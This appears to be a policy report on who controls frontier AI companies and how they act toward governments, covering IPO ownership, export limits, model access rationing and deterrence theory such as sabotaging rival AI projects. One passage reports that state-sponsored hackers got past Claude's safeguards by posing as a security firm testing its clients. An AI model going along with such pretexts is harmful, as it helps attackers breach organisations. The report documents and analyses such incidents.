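| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

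Shareholders elect the other three directors by general vote. If GIC owns only Class A shares, it has less than 1 percent of that vote, and the founders could outvote it even if every other investor sided with it. However, if most of the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A serious disagreement among the founders could therefore give ordinary investors much more influence.

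Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than any foreign government is known to own. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. Amazon could have raised its stake to 23.8 percent by converting all its loans to Anthropic into shares (Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026)).

Cloud companies that invest in Anthropic can influence it without votes. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's meeting revenue targets, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which bill customers and pass the money on after taking a fee (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that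 Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such contractual rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic's cloud partners are American, so their influence ties it more closely to the United States. If Washington ordered them to stop serving Anthropic, the company would lose much of its computing power and nearly half its sales, whatever its other shareholders wanted.

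### Missions addressed to humanity

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither statement mentions the United States. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects.

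Such a mission doesn't settle whether a developer should obey its government. One director might refuse a weapons contract for humanity's sake, while another might accept it for the same reason, fearing that a dictatorship would otherwise get better weapons first. Most people also have no legal way to hold a developer to its mission, because Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders sue directors for neglecting the balance. In a listed company, those shareholders generally need at least $2 million worth of shares.

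Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, the directors they had appointed as of October 2026 included Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term.

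The trust has no authority over day-to-day management, though, and its governing agreement isn't public. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trust may matter more later, since he expects it to run the company once enough founders have left.

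*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes law professor Kevin Frazier, who calls the choice of trustees a gamble on their character. He found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that the board should decide whether to release a dangerous model.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the company but can appoint and remove every director, so even SoftBank can't put anyone on the board without the foundation's consent. Ordinarily, the chief executive or a substitute decides whether to release a model. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, however, the foundation's safety committee can stop a release even when the model meets the company's own safety standards. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker she worries that potential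 profits will dazzle them. To counter this, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board.

Legal powers like these may not be enough if the staff object. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety. The employees also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Their revolt is good evidence of their power, but it doesn't show whether they acted mainly out of loyalty to Altman, commitment to the mission or financial interest.

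### Are the staff loyal to a country?

Many AI researchers in the United States come from countries that the US government distrusts. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. In June 2026, a US export order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models (Fortune (2026)), which could have shut out some of the people who built them.

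A few employees have taken secrets to another country. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. But a handful of convictions is weak evidence about the loyalties of thousands of foreign-born researchers, and American citizens also sell secrets.

Treating foreign-born staff as a threat could drive them away. In 2025 the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. He wrote that about 40 percent of his reason was disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an adversarial nation. The United States lost nothing in this case because he joined another American developer. But if all the American developers adopted similar language, the next researcher who objected might go to DeepSeek.

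Some staff object to working for the American military. Employees got Google to drop Project Maven in 2018, but in April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel's government. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the same uses of AI. OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware team, resigned over the agreement, but nearly everyone else stayed. Staff can evidently defeat a board when almost all of them threaten to leave, as at OpenAI in 2023, but a few hundred signatures have not been enough to stop military work.

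### Bostrom's case for open ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks wide ownership could make AI development fairer. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies sell shares to people and governments around the world while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The companies would strengthen their internal oversight and follow a government's rules for responsible development. Investors would be protected against seizure of their property, and countries could add any international agreements they negotiate. According to Algon's *Open Global Investment* (2025), versions of the plan differ in the number of companies and where they are based, most likely the United States.

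One argument for the plan is that it relies on property law and stock markets, which people already know how to use, whereas a new international organisation would have to build trust from nothing. It could also be fairer than a secret American government project, since people abroad would share in the profits. A foreign government that owned shares would have something to lose if it sabotaged the company. Bostrom calls the plan "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles, and says he isn't strongly convinced of it.

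Anthropic's share sale was a small step in this direction, since the company sold only about 5 percent of itself. Even if all of Anthropic had belonged equally to everyone on Earth, each person's share would have been worth about $180 at the offering price. AGI might make such companies far more valuable, but most of the gain would go to people who could afford shares. Governments can invest on their citizens' behalf, as Singapore does through GIC, though citizens of an autocracy may see little of the money.

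Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host state. Governments have been most likely to seize oil companies when oil prices were high, so a promise not to take over an AI company would be least reliable when its shares had become extremely valuable. A government could also tax away most of the profits without openly breaking the promise.

Open ownership wouldn't give the world much control. Buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares can't outvote its founders. Giving shareholders more votes might make matters worse, because many would want faster growth and could resist a pause for safety. Bostrom's plan leaves that problem mostly to government rules, so its safety depends on how well the host state regulates.

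Shares in an AI developer would not satisfy a government that wants AI for its own armed forces, either. The Chinese government reversed the $2 billion sale of Manus to keep the company out of American ownership, so it is unlikely to accept dividends from an American developer in place of Chinese AI.

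## What foreign policies do AI companies pursue?

In the late 1980s, governments increasingly negotiated with companies as well as with each other, mostly over where the companies would build factories. *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991) called this triangular diplomacy, in which states bargain with states, states with companies, and companies with companies. In its first chapter, Stopford and Strange explained that states now competed less for territory than for the means to create wealth at home, many of which companies controlled. In *Revisiting Rival States*, Stopford (2005) recalled that governments were offering companies many incentives to invest.

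AI developers bargain with governments over both investment and access to models. In May 2026, for example, European Commission officials arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Strange and colleagues also thought it was becoming harder to link a multinational to any one nation. If that is true of AI developers, we would expect them to sometimes treat foreign countries differently than their home state would like.

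### Which countries can use the models?

A developer's most basic foreign policy decision is where to sell. By 2025 Anthropic was refusing customers in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), and OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China. That September, Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere.

Anthropic's new rule covers any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a banned country, according to The Decoder. A Singaporean subsidiary mostly owned by a Beijing company therefore can't use Claude, while a Singaporean company with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder normally can. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data and help intelligence agencies. It also worried about distillation, in which a competitor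 trains its own model on Claude's answers.

No American law required Anthropic's ban. Later that month the Commerce Department adopted a similar 50 percent test, but only for subsidiaries of companies already on its export blacklists. The department suspended the test in November as part of a trade truce with China, but Anthropic did not lift its ban.

Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms helped it commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to learn from Claude. But TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $5 billion a year. The company's willingness to risk that much is fairly good evidence that its leaders meant what they said about China.

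### OpenAI's agreements with governments

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering governments partnerships called OpenAI for Countries. According to OpenAI (2025), a partner country gets help building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a fund for local start-ups. In return, the country invests in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships in the first phase.

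OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" in coordination with the US government. Its security paper for the programme lists three guiding principles that closely resemble US trade policy goals: extending "our technology leadership", building a coalition to promote American-built AI, and keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America (OpenAI).

OpenAI's first partner country was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in American data centres. OpenAI thanked President Trump for making the deal possible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another American developer, opposed large data centres in the Gulf, but the US government sided with OpenAI.

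Many of the later agreements are more modest. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the programme, announced an expansion into education, health and disaster response in January 2026. The first education partners included Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan (Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*). Malta agreed in May to give its citizens free subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus. In November Chile's science minister signed a non-binding memorandum on training civil servants and helping start-ups, which doesn't commit anyone to spend money (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*).

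The US Commerce Department supports the Chilean agreement through its American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The department has chosen 33 groups of companies for the programme and gives them priority in export reviews (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals companies would pursue anyway. OpenAI launched its own programme two months before Trump ordered the government to create one, so it's hard to say the company was simply carrying out state policy.

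### Rationing Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a chosen group of organisations would use the model to fix their software first. The 11 launch partners, which included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, were all American. More than 40 other organisations got access.

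Foreign officials objected quickly. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access and suggested that it shouldn't be limited to a select group of big American corporations (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). The governor of the Bank of England also pressed for access, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations.

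Anthropic answered, "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The worry was reasonable, since every extra user is another chance for the model to leak. Foreigners also benefited from the project, because a flaw that Microsoft fixes in Windows is fixed for Germans too. But a flaw in software that only German banks use would probably go unnoticed unless someone in Germany had the model.

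In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). About five weeks later, after working with the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The White House may have delayed the expansion or influenced who was included, but it evidently didn't keep the number of organisations down.

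The European Union waited longer for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI, meanwhile, gave the European Commission access to its own new model. Around the start of June, Anthropic promised ENISA access to Mythos. The agency received Mythos 5 only in September, and by then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, that ENISA couldn't use (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)).

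The US export order was in force for 18 days of that three-month wait. It may have caused more than 18 days of the delay, because after the government lifted the order, Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). How much of the rest of the delay was Anthropic's choice isn't public.

By November, security teams and biologists could apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2. The company was in effect running a private licensing system for a technology with military uses. It had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

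### Accusing states of misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said with "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences.

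In its September 2026 report, Anthropic also said that someone in China had used Claude to work on an undersea weapons system and that suspected Russian users had tried to build a swarm of attack drones, according to Newman. Anthropic said it had also stopped an Iranian plot to use Claude to target US Navy warships. The next month, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

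Governments once made most accusations of spying by foreign states, but private security companies have also made them for more than a decade. AI developers have unusually good evidence because they can read the instructions that attackers gave the model, but outsiders usually can't check it. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report left out the technical details they needed to confirm its findings or look for the same attackers elsewhere. A user "based in China" also may not be working for the Chinese government.

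The states that American developers accuse of misusing their AI are mostly rivals of the United States. Those states may well misuse it more often, but a developer would also run a much greater risk by exposing its own government's spies. In 2024, in one partial exception, OpenAI named an Israeli company, STOIC, as the source of an influence campaign. Anthropic has not tried to be neutral between states. US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran in the same year that Anthropic blocked Iran's attempt to target American ships.

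### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft then disabled some of the storage and AI services that the unit used.

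There is no public sign that the United States, Israel's closest ally, asked for this decision. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months, and the company had fired several of them. But Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, which made a clash with either government less likely.

The practical effect was probably small. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's instead. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had a similarly small effect.

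Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's data during the review and had relied on its own business records. A cloud company that promises customers privacy may therefore need journalists or whistleblowers to tell it that a state is breaking the company's rules.

### Company heads at the G7 summit

At their annual summit in France in June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had a working lunch with the heads of several AI developers, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of France's Mistral. Altman also met many of the leaders separately. Axios, in an account that a Ukrainian site republished, wrote that the leaders treated the executives as equals and that the executives' companies were now equivalent to nation states.

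The lunch invitation is weak evidence that AI companies and states are equals. During the summit, the US export order was keeping Amodei's two most capable models off the market, and he couldn't restore them without Washington's permission. The leaders also chose whom to invite, and no company could have insisted on a seat.

The executives' proposals were closer to diplomacy. Amodei urged the democracies not to split over AI. Altman wanted an international forum to set common testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, and Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States. Common standards would also benefit the companies, since passing one set of tests is cheaper than passing a separate set in each country. Altman also told the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to laboratories like his, and said no single laboratory should make the decisions.

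### Do the companies follow their home state?

These cases can be sorted by whether the company followed the US government, anticipated it or opposed it.

| Company decision | US government's position | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi | Trump supported the deal | Followed |
| Reports on Chinese, Russian and Iranian misuse | Accuses the same states | Followed |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies | Had no such rule for AI services | Anticipated |
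| First rationing of Mythos Preview | Had no rule on its release | Anticipated |
| April plan to share Mythos more widely | Objected | Opposed, then consulted |
| Microsoft's withdrawal from Unit 8200 | Supported Israel, made no known request | Opposed, but only mildly |

The "followed" label covers companies that agreed with the government as well as those that obeyed it, because nobody had to order companies to report Iranian misuse. Anthropic restricted access before Washington did, and Washington later went further by blocking all foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Opposition was rare and cautious, and no company defied a formal order in these cases. SpaceX came closest to open opposition when it refused to extend Starlink to Crimea, if the Pentagon did press Musk to agree.

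The pattern fits Gilpin's view that multinationals reflect the policies of their home governments better than it fits the 1991 claim that companies were becoming hard to tie to one nation. Altman told the G7 leaders that OpenAI was an American company and would follow American law. But six well-known cases aren't a representative sample. If a company drops a plan because the US government might object, outsiders will probably never hear about it.

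The companies have room to pursue their own foreign policies. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about the Gulf and dealt with the EU very differently in the spring of 2026, though both are based in the United States. They seem to have the most freedom on questions that the US government hasn't decided or doesn't care much about, such as whether a European agency gets a model in June or September.

Companies also affect one another's relations with governments, the third side of Strange and Stopford's triangle. Ross Douthat's column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives an example. Amazon, despite its stake in Anthropic, found a way past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The White House learned of this and was not satisfied with Anthropic's response, and the export order followed.

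### What can host states do?

Governments outside the United States complain that they depend on decisions they can't appeal. Anthropic can refuse to serve a German bank, and the bank has no obvious court to turn to. The US government can also cut off a customer whom the developer wants to serve. Douthat warns that if economies come to run on AI models made and regulated in America, the US government "will control the on-off switch".

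Some governments had begun to reduce their dependence on American technology before the June export order. The European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). American AI is harder to replace because the models from Mistral, Europe's only developer near the frontier, are behind the American ones.

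The EU can also use its laws. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. A Commission spokesman had said that spring that the EU would then make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. But a regulator's right to examine a model for risks is different from permission to use it to protect a power grid. A developer that dislikes the rules can also keep its model out of Europe.

AI companies usually say that a partner country keeps control over how it uses AI. "We’ll provide the engine, and they’re going to be providing the steering," OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in 2025 (Fortune (2025)). At the G7 summit, Altman said that OpenAI recognised and valued the sovereignty of the democracies attending.

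This answer is only partly convincing. A government has legal authority over a data centre on its territory and probably over the data inside. But OpenAI's security paper requires the company's direct approval for any access to its models or information systems. OpenAI also assesses the risks before each new deployment and may decide that a model is unsuitable for a particular site. The partner country can direct how a model is used, but OpenAI decides which model it gets, and the US government can order OpenAI to switch it off.

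An open weights model would solve this problem, because a government could keep running its copy whatever the developer or its home state decided. A somewhat weaker model that nobody can withdraw may be the better choice for a hospital's paperwork. But a government would want the best model available to find flaws in a power grid before an attacker does, and in 2026 Anthropic was offering its best model only to organisations it had vetted.

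Douthat thinks the fear of dependence may be exaggerated, partly because Europe has leverage through other technologies. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But if the Netherlands blocked sales of these machines, American developers could keep using the chips they already had, probably for years, whereas the June export order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers almost at once.

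## Do deterrence and arms control theory apply to AI built by companies?

European governments mostly want access to American AI, but China's government may come to want assurance that no American company will build a system powerful enough to threaten its survival. The US government may want the same assurance from China. The Cold War superpowers handled similar fears with deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain, and with arms control, which means agreed limits on weapons. Scholars developed theories of both mainly for weapons that states owned.

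### What does nuclear deterrence assume about the owner of a weapon?

Nuclear deterrence theory generally assumes that a state owns the weapons, that its leaders control their use, that those leaders can signal their intentions, and that a rival can punish the state if it attacks. All four assumptions fit private AI developers poorly.

Private companies did much of the work on American nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. The act also made information about weapon design secret, even if a private person came up with it. General Electric, Union Carbide and others continued to run the plants, but as contractors who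 couldn't sell the product to anyone else. In 1954 Congress let companies own power reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the weapons.

AI developers differ from those contractors because they own what they make, choose who may buy it and decide when to start on the next model. This also affects what governments know. Pruet and colleagues write that nuclear strategy depended on technical input from nuclear scientists, and that AI strategy will need the same from AI laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission could demand such information from scientists it paid, but AI laboratories now decide much of what they share.

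Control of AI built by companies is split between the state and the company, unlike control of nuclear weapons. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and since the 1960s the government has fitted many weapons with locks that need a code. The armed forces control an AI model once they have installed it. Anthropic, for example, couldn't see or switch off the military's copy of Claude. But rivals may fear the training of a new system more than the use of an old one, and a company's chief executive decides when to train.

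A developer could weaken nuclear deterrence by accident, just by selling a good research tool. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that a threatened state could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons, and that no attacker could test a disarming strike beforehand.

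Signalling is harder still, because a president may tell Beijing that the United States doesn't seek dominance through AI while American executives tell investors that their next model will transform the world. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND advises Washington not to oversell AI's military potential to an insecure rival, but he admits that the government has a small voice compared with companies trying to attract investment.

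Foreign governments may not distinguish between what a company says and what its government says. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power. The paper concludes that private ownership matters less than it seems, since a government can buy what companies build and rivals may assume that it already controls them. This is a good argument about how threatening American AI looks, but the same assumption makes reassurance harder, because China could blame the US government for a project that US officials knew little about.

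Patell and Guest also explain why even a government's promise of restraint might fail. A country that becomes overwhelmingly powerful has more to gain from breaking its promise, and its leaders or their aims may change. When a company develops the AI, the company's leaders can also change their minds, and its board can replace them without an election.

### Whom does the threat of punishment reach?

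A foreign government can harm a company's staff, buildings and finances, but most of the damage from a war would fall on others. A threat that would deter a state may therefore not deter a company.

Suppose a developer expects to gain $300 billion by finishing a very powerful system, and a foreign government threatens sabotage. The sabotage would destroy the project and $50 billion of the developer's equipment, and the conflict that followed would cost the rest of the country $1 trillion. If *p* is the chance of sabotage, the expected results in billions of dollars are:

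Developer: 300(1 − *p*) − 50*p*

Whole country: 300(1 − *p*) − 1,050*p*

The developer expects to profit until the chance of sabotage reaches about 86 percent, but the country expects to lose once that chance passes about 22 percent. Between those figures, the company would carry on even though a government weighing the national interest would stop.

The numbers are invented, and investors could be more cautious than the formula implies. A bank might refuse to lend for a data centre that a foreign power had threatened. The home state could also close the gap by forbidding the project or making the developer pay for the wider risk. Deterring the company would then depend on whether its own government was willing and legally able to act.

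### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, at the time.

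The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use the superintelligence, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every major power expected this, none would openly bid for dominance.

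Hendrycks and his co-authors describe increasingly severe actions a state could take against an AI project. It could start by spying on the project, then have an insider or hacker secretly sabotage a training run. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. They want states to agree on what would trigger each step, and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services.

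MAIM aims to disable an AI project before it finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. This approach suits private developers fairly well, because a saboteur can wreck a training run whoever owns it. In the invented example above, a rival that could make failure almost certain would deter even the company.

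### What changes when the target belongs to a company?

Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose and one owner, a data centre used for AI may serve many customers. Anthropic, for example, rents computers from cloud companies whose other customers may include banks and hospitals, so an attack on a shared site's cooling system could harm people with no connection to AI research. A developer's data centre may also be in another country. An attack on OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi would be an attack on the United Arab Emirates, which has no say over what OpenAI trains.

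Sabotage can work as a warning only if the people it is meant to warn notice it. A spoiled training run might look like a software fault, and a company that recognises an attack may not tell the government. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before, and that the company had not told the FBI because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. If a foreign state used such a break-in to warn the US government, the government might never learn of it.

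A rival could also exploit a company's need for local consent. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that foreign information campaigns could amplify existing anger at data centres and at the power and water projects that serve them. Such campaigns would be cheap and easy to deny. They would also give companies an excuse to dismiss real local opposition as foreign interference.

MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But developers have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, and the same protection makes sabotage harder. A company's board would also struggle to justify to shareholders weakening its defences to reassure China. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that it would be difficult to leave American AI deliberately exposed,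 partly because several private companies own it.

Some American experts want the United States to deter the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap. It proposes a detailed secret policy and a short public warning, backed by penalties such as economic sanctions.

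### The critics' case, and the replies

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that continues its project and is sabotaged loses little more than if it had halted the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This answer is weaker for companies, whose spending would reveal less because they might buy the same protection simply to keep competitors out.

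Rivals might also misjudge a project's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a threat of sabotage gives a developer one more reason to hide its progress, including from its own government if an inspection deal might lead officials to share what they learn.

David Abecassis argues that once AI systems can do AI research without people, a project might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would more likely take months or years. They treat fully autonomous research as a line that states should not let a rival cross, and argue that the line doesn't have to be exact, since vague American threats seem to have deterred destructive cyberattacks on the power grid. But a power failure is obvious, whereas a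 company hands research over to AI gradually and in private, and its managers may disagree about whether they have crossed the line.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could reliably identify a saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters a project even if nobody knows who would carry it out. Their reply holds when the aim is to stop a project, but not when an attack is supposed to warn a rival that worse will follow, because the rival has to know who is warning it and about what.

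*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises perhaps the most serious problem. If developers, including private companies, became very good at stopping hackers and other saboteurs, a rival that wanted to halt a project would have only missiles left, which would be dangerously unstable.

Other strategists would make attacks less tempting rather than threaten to carry them out. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want a more resilient American AI industry that could keep operating after an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience requires spare power supplies and duplicate sites, which companies may refuse to pay for unless a law or a government contract covers the cost. Resilience still seems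 a better first step than MAIM, because it threatens nobody and would also help after an ordinary fire.

### When can states verify an arms control agreement?

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement comply with it. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology largely determine how hard this is.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, come from different factories and are kept in different places, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because inspectors learn about many things besides the weapon.

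| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: agreements with spying or limited inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". For technologies there, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but can't accept them without exposing other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe studied 29 historical episodes and found that states failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone.

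Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect Soviet space launch sites, because the same rockets were used for missiles and space launches. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in underground silos and launching spacecraft from large open pads, so the Americans could tell the two apart from a distance and stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons as they took on more jobs. Each superpower feared that the other's repair craft could also destroy satellites, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times.

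In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. This is plausible because the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes. But it is an extrapolation, because their original study left out technologies such as electricity, which improve weapons but are not weapons themselves.

### Why do inspectors visit chemical plants but not biological laboratories?

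The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a treaty between states can cover private property. A company that makes or uses more than a set amount of certain chemicals reports this to its government, which passes the information to an international organisation in The Hague. Its inspectors visit some of the plants, and before the pandemic they visited about 240 a year. They check records and equipment, but the company can cover machinery that would reveal trade secrets.

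American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, and Vaynman and Volpe report that the industry faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed out. Even with the industry's help, the United States was slow to put the treaty into effect. The Senate approved it in April 1997, Congress passed a law to apply it to companies in October 1998, and inspectors first visited American industrial plants in 2000.

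The treaty has had failures. Syria joined in 2013 and hid part of its programme, and Britain found that Russia had used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. But these were state programmes, which routine visits to private plants were never likely to uncover.

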